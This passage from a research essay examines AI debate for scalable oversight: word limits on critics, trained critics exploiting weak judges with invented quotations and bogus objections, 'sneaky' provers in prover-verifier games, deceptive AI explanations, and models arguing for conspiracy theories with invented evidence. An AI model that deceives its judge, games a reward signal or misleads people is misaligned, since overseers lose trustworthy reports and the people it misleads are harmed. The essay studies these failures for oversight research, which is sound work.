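They acknowledge that the limit makes critiques less nuanced and clear, even where more detail could plausibly help the judge. In particular, they think it prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. Their summary of the work adds that a limit meant to stop hacking may also block substantive critiques, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. They did not measure these effects. They call for ways of balancing the debate that restrict the critic less, and think other rules or a different judge prompt might help.

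### What fits into a hundred words

In one transcript that Kenton and colleagues published, an honest critic succeeds under a 100-word limit. The problem concerns three positive numbers and asks for the smallest possible product of two quantities, E and F, that add up to 8. The product is E × (8 − E), which gets smaller the further E is from 4. The generator worked out that E could not be below about 3.62, took 3.62 as its smallest value, and arrived at a product of about 15.86.

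But the generator had shown only that E cannot be lower than 3.62, not that it can get that low. No three positive numbers that satisfy the conditions give a value below about 3.81, so the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic said in about 70 words that 3.62 is not attainable, because at that value a certain cubic equation has only one real solution and the problem requires three.

The critic claimed that the equation has only one solution but didn't explain why. The judge confirmed this itself over several long paragraphs and ruled against the generator. The bare claim was enough because a competent judge then knew what to check. A judge that had never seen cubic equations could not have checked the claim, and an honest critic would have needed far more than 70 words to teach it how.

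In another transcript the solution was right, but the critic accused the generator of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge again checked the algebra line by line and dismissed the accusation. In both cases the judge supplied the explanation that was missing from the critique. Short critiques are therefore safest when the judge can do much of the mathematics unaided.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge. They switched off its private reasoning and made it answer in fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Critics mostly bluffed, and the judge was easily swayed. They made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, often in bold type and capital letters. These bluffs were short enough to fit within a word limit. The quotation checker from the reading-comprehension debates would have caught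 the invented quotations.

The weak judge became more reliable when the generator could reply to the critique. With both a critique and a reply, its accuracy came close to the stronger judge's with a critique alone. The replies were worse than this result suggests, however, because the generator also used capital letters and accusations.

### Whom the limit restricts

The two debaters in this format don't have fixed roles as the honest and the deceptive one. Which is which depends on whether the solution is right:

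| The solution | Honest debater | Deceptive debater | Side that the limit restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Generator, with no limit on the solution | Critic, limited | Deceptive |
| Wrong | Critic, limited | Generator, with no limit on the solution | Honest |

When the solution is right, the word limit protects it from a long, false critique, and the honest side loses nothing. When the solution is wrong, the generator can defend it at any length, but the honest critic has at most 150 words to show what is wrong with it. The limit was meant to neutralise verbosity bias, but in this case the bias may favour the wrong solution.

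The word limit restricts an honest critic more often when the questions are harder. Near its peak, the generator was right on about three problems in four, so the limit restricted a deceptive critic three times as often as an honest one. On questions that the generator gets right one time in five, the limit would restrict an honest critic in four debates out of five.

A word limit can be worth having even if it sometimes keeps an honest critic from explaining an error. In the invented example above, the judge accepted 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose that a tighter limit prevents some good objections, and the judge now accepts 40% of the wrong ones. The difference in reward falls from 50 points to 40. This loss is much smaller than the one caused by a critic that has learned to win every debate, which leaves a difference of less than 7 points. The comparison is reasonable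 for competition mathematics, where many errors come down to a single false step. Where explaining an error takes a page, wrong solutions might survive almost as often as right ones, and the generator would learn little with or without the limit.

Restricting the generator instead does not look promising. In runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked the generator to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a length limit, so that the judge could check small pieces. Accuracy peaked lower than with unrestricted solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. A strict debate format would require similar steps from every debater, and here they helped neither the solver nor the judge.

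### A critic rewarded for the truth

Kenton and colleagues also asked whether a critic can learn to lead the judge to the truth. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. One critic had to decide for itself whether each solution was right, and it learned this reasonably well. The other was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

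The same model could evidently recognise a wrong solution, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment. They think it is much harder to learn to convince a judge that a flawed solution is wrong than to learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

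This is the closest the study comes to the main worry about a ban, that the honest side needs more from the debate format than the deceptive side does. Explanation is supposed to help an honest critic that knows the answer and still can't convince the judge. But the researchers did not compare this critic's progress under different word limits, and more words would not have helped if the judge was just erratic.

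In most of the main runs, the critic's prompt described it as an honest broker whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. But attacking earned more reward, and by the end the critic rarely conceded anything and behaved just like one told to make the strongest case against every solution. It sometimes pointed out steps that were missing, and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number could be complex.

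### Does the critic have to train at all?

A word limit is necessary because the critic learns to exploit the judge. The limit wouldn't be needed for this purpose if an untrained critic worked just as well.

Arcadia Alignment found some support for this in the study described earlier, in which solutions became more convincing and less correct. It generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then simulated training by picking the texts the judge scored most favourably for each side. This took about 52,500 model calls per question, so the study used only 28 questions, which covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, but picking the most effective critiques made no significant difference compared with picking them at random.

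Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs. A fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. Choosing the best of ten or twenty existing solutions puts limited pressure on the judge, while a generator in full training can discover ways to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment's researchers similarly suggest that a stronger critic may start to help only once the generator has learned to get past an ordinary one.

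Their experiment also suggests that a word limit can help an honest critic by removing text that hurts its case. To save money, they ran the debaters without private reasoning. The critic would announce a flaw, realise it wasn't one, and repeat this a few times before finding a real error. By then, they report, the judge was very suspicious of the critic. A critic that could think privately and then write 50 words would have shown the judge only the real error.

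Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but without effective safeguards the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the problems. Wells and colleagues had to handicap their model by shortening its private reasoning, because it could already solve most of their problems before training.

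A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still favors right solutions over wrong ones. Even if the judge rejects most of both, better answers earn the generator slightly more reward. But that advantage shrinks as the critic gets better at fooling the judge, so the improvement may not last through longer training or on harder problems.

### When a critique helps a weak judge

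*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines which critics are worth listening to, without training any models. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker judge then ruled on the answer. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a challenger.

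The judge's score weighted its accuracy on right and wrong answers equally. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only in pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

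In the pairings where debate failed, the judge checked answers less often when a critic took part. When one such judge, gpt-oss-20B, ruled correctly, it had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of cases after hearing only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic also took part. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking in at least 91% of the cases they ruled on correctly. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis.

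Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails or a square in the puzzle that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Both are checkable evidence in the strictest sense and take few words to state. In programming, a ban on explanation might therefore leave the most useful part of a critique untouched, but many other subjects have no equivalent of a failing input.

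Elasky and colleagues found that when their critics made mistakes, they mostly agreed with wrong answers and seldom invented faults in right ones. When DeepMind's trained critics made mistakes, they mostly invented faults in right answers, because they earned nothing for agreeing. A word limit may therefore help most when the reward pushes critics to attack, and may only hinder critics that are free to agree.

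The studies also disagree about whether the debate should continue after the first critique:

| Study | How the debaters improved | Effect of adding a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Full training on mathematics | Helped a weakened judge, made no difference to the standard one |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among many samples | Helped on programming and puzzles, hurt on formal proofs |
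| Elasky and colleagues | No training or selection | No measurable effect |

Adding turns is one way to let an honest debater say more while keeping each turn short. DeepMind's weakened judge needed the reply, which suggests that the chance to say more matters most when the judge can check little itself. Elasky and colleagues caution that turns that don't change a verdict could still be useful in training.

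### Solutions that are easy to check

Debaters can also learn to write for a weak judge without any limit on length. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a method called a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that fool it. The researchers repeat the training in rounds so that the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

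The researchers then gave solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Training for a small verifier had made correct solutions clearer to humans, even though the prover had never written for them, but it had also produced a model that was better at misleading them. Clear writing helped whichever side the reward favoured, so the training was useful only because the researchers could keep the helpful prover and discard the sneaky one.

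The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a "legibility tax". Training for correctness alone, however, made solutions harder to follow.

Elasky and colleagues point out that prover-verifier games optimise for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. The games also need an answer key to determine which solutions count as helpful and which as sneaky. DeepMind trained debaters without an answer key, and the results suggest two lessons about what debaters lose when their arguments are restricted.

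Kenton and colleagues told the generator that the judge might be less capable and asked it to make its reasoning exceptionally easy to follow, but left it free to decide how. With a critic, accuracy peaked 2.6 points below training on the answer key. Accuracy fell much further when they imposed numbered steps with length caps. The judge's mistakes also contribute to the 2.6-point gap, so it doesn't measure only the loss from making the reasoning easier to follow.

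A model doesn't have to solve a problem in the same text in which it explains the solution. The generator at DeepMind worked in private first and then wrote an explanation for the judge. This should make a word limit less harmful, since the private work can be as untidy as the problem requires. But the judge sees only what the model chose to present, and the model can present a wrong solution as carefully as a right one.

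## Explanations against sources: experiments in fact-checking

An AI model can present a wrong answer as carefully as a right one, so an explanation helps only readers who can tell the difference. Fact-checking researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them a claim, giving them some help from an AI system, and asking whether the claim is true. Some people get an explanation and others get only the passages it is based on, so the effect of the explanation is easier to isolate than in most debate experiments. Most of these studies resemble consultancy, because a single system gives its answer and nobody contradicts it.

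### Ten passages or one paragraph

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to compose statements that would fool other people. Half were true, and checking any of them took at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers divided the people into five groups of 16:

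1. The first group saw only the claim.
2. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked out, about 1,900 words in all.
3. The third saw a short explanation instead. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had received the same ten paragraphs and gave a verdict with reasons.
4. The fourth saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
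5. The fifth saw the ten paragraphs and the single explanation.

ChatGPT's own verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the results look very different for the other 22%:

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
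| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are averages of the columns to their right, weighted by how often ChatGPT was right.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims about as accurately as people who read the passages ChatGPT had worked from, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When the explanation was right, readers were 8 points more accurate than with the passages, a benefit that a ban would give up. When it was wrong, they were 19 points less accurate than with the passages and did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

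Explanations gave accuracy 8 points higher than passages when the explainer was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong, so they help more than passages only if the explainer is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right only slightly more often than that. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and at that rate the same figures would give 61% accuracy with explanations and about 67% with passages. This is a rough projection from small groups, and people who knew how often the consultant was wrong would presumably trust it less.

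Explanations do better when compared with no help. A correct explanation raised accuracy by 26 points, from 61% to 87%, while a wrong one lowered it by 14, from 49% to 35%. So explanation favours the truth when the alternative is the claim alone, but not when it is a set of sources that the reader can understand.

ChatGPT's wrong explanations were unintentional, and some were easy to spot. For example, it called false the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Contradictions like this were the most common reason people rejected a wrong explanation. A capable deceptive debater would avoid them, so the 35% may understate how far a deliberate liar could mislead people.

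The condition with explanations for both sides resembles a debate with one turn each and no replies. It raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where the verdict was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history by number of wins. The explanation for the claim gave his rank as third, and the explanation against it gave his rank as fifth. A reader with only these two explanations could not tell which was true, although one line from a reliable source would have settled it. Overall, people did no better with explanations for both sides than with passages.

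These results are from the summer of 2023, and today's models make fewer such errors. A newer experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI system was and whether its advice was correct, and let people open the underlying evidence at any time. People relied on the evidence throughout. They opened it less often when they had an explanation in ordinary language, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Warren concludes that evidence and explanation together offer valuable support, whereas Si and colleagues found no significant gain from combining them. Both results suggest that people partly substitute an explanation for looking at the sources, which is a problem mainly when they can't see that something is wrong with the explanation.

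### Reasons attached to a false label

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations meant to mislead. In the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), for a total of 11,780 ratings. After each rating, an AI system gave feedback, and people could revise their answer. About half the people received only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while the rest also received a reason for the label. On about half the headlines the feedback was deceptive, calling a true headline false or a false one true. GPT-3, an older model, wrote the reasons by completing sentences that began "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because".

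A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Neither trust in AI nor a high score on a test of careful thinking reduced the extra effect of the explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

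Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suspect that deceptive explanations benefit from novelty and emotion, as false news does. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, so an honest explanation had little left to change, while a deceptive one could push them across most of the scale. These larger changes therefore don't show that a lie is more convincing than the truth to someone who starts out undecided.

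The honest explanations were often poor. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Danry and colleagues list the headlines with their explanations. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The honest explanation was that he had been in Poland in March, which was true but didn't show that he had visited troops there. The deceptive explanation falsely claimed that he had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might be sent there, which would refute the headline if true.

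Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the headline's label is correct. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a gap about as large as the amount explanations had added to belief on average. So people often noticed when the reasons for a falsehood didn't support it. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People may need a valid reason to accept a false story but doubt a true one even when the reason is invalid, which would also help explain why the critics trained at DeepMind could win with weak objections. The study used only 28 headlines, so a few unusual explanations could have shaped this pattern.

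A ban on explanation would have stopped very little of this. GPT-3's reasons were mostly one or two factual statements, which a format of bare claims and evidence allows. The study compared a verdict alone with a verdict plus claims, and the claims caused the harm. True premises cannot guarantee a false label, so the valid deceptive explanations had to contain a falsehood, and checking the facts would have caught them. Invalid ones could consist entirely of true statements, and readers had to notice that these were irrelevant.

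The earlier version also tested trivia questions on another group of about 600 people. On these questions, a deceptive explanation had no significant effect beyond that of a deceptive label. These results deserve less weight because one of the published examples is mislabelled. It treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, but flight recorders are bright orange, so the explanation classed as deceptive was correct.

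### Taking an honest explainer apart

Neither experiment shows which parts of an honest explanation make it effective. Research on conspiracy theories comes closer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The AI had less success against true theories. According to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), it could not talk people out of believing in MK-Ultra, a real CIA programme that experimented on unwitting subjects, and some conversations strengthened people's belief in such theories.

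In a follow-up, *Just the facts*, the researchers changed one feature of these conversations at a time. They assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4:

| What the researchers changed | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|
| They told people that the AI wanted to change their minds | Yes |
| They asked people to debate the AI | Yes |
| The AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
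| The AI was concise | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence | No |

The researchers found that only the AI's reasoning-based tactics helped to explain how much people changed their minds. People who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. The speaker's identity seems to matter little. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people, and belief still fell when people thought the AI was human. The original dialogues also worked on people who strongly distrust AI, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024).

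This result supports the case for restriction, since an honest speaker could do without the ingredients a ban might remove but needed the facts it would keep. The version with facts and no other persuasion is about as close to bare claims and evidence as anyone has come with human judges. The experiment also restricted only the honest side, which avoids the ambiguity of comparisons that restrict both sides at once.

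But the AI could still choose facts that addressed each person's reasons and explain the connection. Some facts don't need that explanation. For example, a common argument holds that fire could not have brought down the World Trade Center because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. An honest debater can reply that steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, far below its melting point. People already know that a building can collapse when its beams weaken, so this fact answers the objection on its own.

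Choosing the right facts for the listener probably matters too. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs that appeared within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the shooting was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The 789 participants either had a five-turn conversation about the shooting with an AI model, read a fixed fact sheet, or chatted with an AI model about something else. The conversation about the shooting reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two groups combined. Since that comparison mixes fact-sheet readers with people who learned nothing about the shooting, it gives only a rough idea of how much the conversation added to the facts. If the main benefit was that the AI answered each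 person's own doubts, a debate under a ban could provide the same benefit by letting the judge ask questions.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

None of this shows what a deceptive speaker can do with the same tools. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so the model arguing against the theory was nearly always the honest one.

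The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed in the first experiment and the standard version in the second. In both, they told the model it could invent evidence. In the third, they instead told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
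|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When the models could lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people rated the model arguing for the theory as less adversarial, and said it made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. That may be because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the honest model had to contradict them. Honest arguments still produced more large changes of mind. In that experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

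Telling GPT-4o to be truthful left the honest side's effect almost unchanged and cut the deceptive side's by more than half. That cut overstates what the rule would do in a debate, because in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. A debater trained to win would not change sides. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect, so a third is a better estimate of the deceptive side's loss.

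The remaining effect came largely from accurate information that emphasized suggestive facts or left out important context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Results from the newer models are consistent with this. When arguing for a theory, Claude made about half as many false claims as Gemini but changed people's beliefs more, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. The fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points.

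The truthfulness rule restricted what the models could assert but let them explain freely, so it tested a different remedy from a ban on explanation. It weakened the deceptive side far more than the honest one, as defenders of restriction hope a ban would. But GPT-4o followed the rule because its instructions told it to. A debate would need a way to enforce the rule, such as the program that checked quotations in the reading-comprehension experiments.

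### When somebody answers the explanation

Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave people with false beliefs, so they added a correction, which is the closest thing to an opponent in these experiments. After a model had argued for a theory, people read a notice that the model might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after the correction, to about 6 points below where it had started. One person was 49% sure at first that the government spreads chemical trails to control behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o's arguments, and 10% sure after the correction.

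In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the honest side also had a corrective conversation, and the honest side's effect persisted afterward. Rebuttal therefore weakened the deceptive explanations and left the honest ones mostly intact, as the case for debate predicts. But the conditions were easier than in a debate. The notice warned people before the rebuttal began, and a debate judge gets no such warning. The second model was also trying to correct falsehoods, whereas an honest debater's opponent tries to make true statements look false.

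Explanation does not reliably favour the truthful side when it goes unanswered. ChatGPT's explanations made people more accurate when ChatGPT was right and less accurate when it was wrong. GPT-3's deceptive explanations made its false labels more persuasive, and models that were free to lie moved people about as far from the truth as towards it. The truthful side gained an advantage when a rule limited the other side to accurate claims, and the corrections show that a reply can undo the deceptive side's gains.

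The main limit of this evidence is that in most of these studies no opponent answered the explanation. An opponent can change how much an explanation is worth, as the human debates over stories showed. Si and colleagues showed two rival explanations, but neither side could reply to the other. With one more turn, the side that put Joe Torre fifth could have quoted a source for his rank and asked the other side for one.

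## Analogies: how they help a judge who lacks the concept, and how they mislead

A reliable source could have settled whether Joe Torre ranked third or fifth. Other disputes stay open even when both sides agree on every fact, because the judge can't see what follows from the facts. An analogy can help with these by giving the judge a familiar case to reason about instead.

### What an analogy carries across

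The psychologist Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, calls the familiar domain the base and the unfamiliar one the target. Her main example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system:

1. The hearer matches objects in the base with objects in the target. The sun stands for the nucleus and a planet for the electron.
2. The hearer drops the properties of single objects. The sun is yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is.
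3. The hearer keeps relations between objects. The sun attracts the planet and the planet revolves around it, so the nucleus attracts the electron and the electron revolves around the nucleus.

In symbols, if the base objects b₁ and b₂ stand for the target objects t₁ and t₂, the analogy maps the relation R(b₁, b₂) to R(t₁, t₂) but does not carry over the property A(b₁).

People also leave some relations out when they draw an analogy. The sun is hotter than the planet, but nobody infers that the nucleus is hotter than the electron. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer to carry over relations that depend on one another. Mass, attraction, distance and motion form a connected system, since a weaker attraction would let the planet move further away, but temperature is not part of that system.

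These rules concern how the hearer's knowledge is organised, not whether the conclusion is true. Gentner notes that analogies can also convey mistaken ideas, and that people have to judge separately whether the result is plausible. Her earlier *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (1980) gives the comparison of light to water waves as an analogy that helps people reason, and the comparison of chemical processes to life processes such as putrefaction as one that misleads them. Telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of the target, so the judges who most need analogies are also the least able to notice bad ones.

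A debater can state the same relations without an analogy by saying that the hydrogen atom is a central force system. A format of bare claims would allow that sentence, but it would help only a judge who already knows what a central force system is.

### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) measured how much an analogy can help. They gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

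Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Roads lead to it from all sides, but mines on them will blow up any large force. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together.

| What students had before the puzzle | Proposed rays from several directions |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
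| A story with the same manoeuvre but a different problem, and a hint to use it | 49% |
| The fortress story and a hint to use it | 76% |
| The fortress story memorised with two others, no hint | 20% |
| The fortress story memorised with two others, and a hint | 92% |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 142 students, who could reread their story while they worked. In the 49% version, the general has to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Other students had rated the two stories about equally suggestive of the solution. The parade story probably helped less because its problem didn't match the doctor's, which fits Gentner's view that people carry over connected relations.

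The last two rows come from a smaller experiment with 27 students, who thought they were taking a memory test. Three of the 15 who got no hint proposed the solution, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of them had noticed the connection. Pedone (2001) sums up their experiments with typical solution rates of 10% without a story and 30% with one, plus roughly 50 percentage points more after a hint.

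A judge who gets no analogy from the debaters is unlikely to think of one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), early research found that people often fail to recall a useful case stored in memory and tend to recall superficially similar cases instead. Other researchers later disputed these findings.

The jump from 8% to 76% overstates how much a ban would hurt an honest debater, though. Gick and Holyoak's students had to invent a solution, while a judge only chooses between answers that the debaters have stated. When Gick and Holyoak asked 20 students who didn't know the puzzle to choose between weak rays from several directions and strong rays sent down the oesophagus, 15 chose the weak rays. Eleven of them gave a sensible reason, that strong rays would damage the lining of the oesophagus. An honest debater could have won over these 15 by stating the solution,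 but analogies matter to a judge who hears the right answer and still can't see why it is right.

The experiments also show that an analogy can keep people from thinking of other solutions. Of the students who had no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue directly, for example by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had the fortress story. One student in an earlier experiment liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others. A judge who accepts one debater's analogy may likewise stop considering whatever it leaves out.

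The other harm came from analogies that didn't fit. In another experiment, 45 students first had to work out how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 42% then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the rest. Spreading the treatment doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives the same total dose as the tumour. The general's plan works because the soldiers can gather outside the fortress before they attack, which rays can't do beside a tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked students to write down even the ideas they rejected, so some may have known that this one would fail.

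### Electricity as water and as a crowd

Even good analogies mislead on some questions. Textbooks often compare electricity to water flowing through pipes, but some people picture a crowd pushing through a passage. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) compared how people reason with each analogy.

In both pictures, the current is how much flows past a point in a given time, the voltage is how hard the battery pushes it, and a resistor is a narrow place that holds it back. Beginners often work with a simple rule: more push gives more flow, and more obstacles give less. The rule gives the right answer when someone connects two batteries or two resistors in series, one after the other. It fails when they are in parallel, side by side:

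| Circuit | Current compared with one battery and one resistor | The beginner's rule | A picture that gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | More | More | One water tank on top of another, which doubles the pressure |
| Two batteries in parallel | The same | More | Two tanks at the same level, which leave the pressure as it was |
| Two resistors in series | Less | Less | A crowd passing through one gate and then another |
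| Two resistors in parallel | More | Less | A crowd with two gates to choose from |

Comparing electric current to a moving crowd gives people little help with combinations of batteries, because a crowd has no obvious equivalent of a battery. Comparing it to flowing water explains batteries well, but it leads people to count the obstacles in the pipes and wrongly conclude that two resistors always reduce the flow.

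In the first experiment, Gentner and Gentner asked 36 students with little physics about these circuits and then asked how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently thought of flowing water and eight of moving objects. The water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. This is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the result was right at the usual threshold for significance. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so the two groups might have differed in other ways.

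In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the pictures to 18 students, who all learned Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance). One group also learned to picture water driven by a pump, a second group water flowing from a reservoir, and a third group mice running through gates while a loudspeaker urged them on. On questions about current with parallel resistors, the mice group got 93% right, the reservoir group 70% and the pump group 58%.

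So the choice of analogy can make a large difference. But every group had an analogy, so the experiment can't show how students would have done with Ohm's law alone, which is roughly what a ban on analogies would leave them.

All three analogies are reasonable ways to teach electricity. A deceptive debater can use the ordinary comparison with water pipes to convince the judge that parallel resistors reduce the current, without inventing anything.

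### Misconceptions in medical students

An analogy can also mislead people after it has helped them. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988), which studied this problem in medical education, argues that a simple analogy that gives beginners a first grasp of a concept can later stop them from understanding it properly, because they tend to limit the concept to the part the analogy covers.

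Spiro and colleagues give the example of comparing a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. The comparison conveys how the back-and-forth movements of many small parts can produce one large movement. But it also suggests that the parts pull in unison, as oars do, when they actually grip and let go at different times. They recommend teaching several analogies together, so that each corrects what another gets wrong. Shute (1996), who worked on a similar idea for computer-based teaching, thinks these dangers may apply more to complex knowledge than to simple concepts.

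A judge has an easier task than a medical student because the judge needs to understand only the point in dispute. The rowing crew analogy is good enough for a single verdict unless the dispute is about timing. But a person who judges many debates on the same subject could carry a misconception from one to the next, even if the debater who introduced it was honest.

Debate partly provides the remedy, because the judge hears analogies from two sides. However, each debater picks analogies that support its own answer, rather than ones that complete the other debater's analogies.

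### Turning the knobs

Some comparisons get the judge to feel sure about a familiar case and then apply that feeling to an unfamiliar one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intuition pumps" for thought experiments built to do this, in a 1980 reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book for answering messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. He concludes that a computer can't understand anything just by running a program. Dennett objected that the scene draws attention to the man and away from the program, which would have to be enormously complicated.

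Dennett valued good intuition pumps and recommended a way to test them, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter. You treat the thought experiment as a device with many knobs, turn them one at a time, and check whether the intuition survives. In the Chinese room, you might give the man billions of rules or speed him up until he works as fast as a brain. If changing a detail makes the intuition disappear, you have to ask whether the real case has the original detail.

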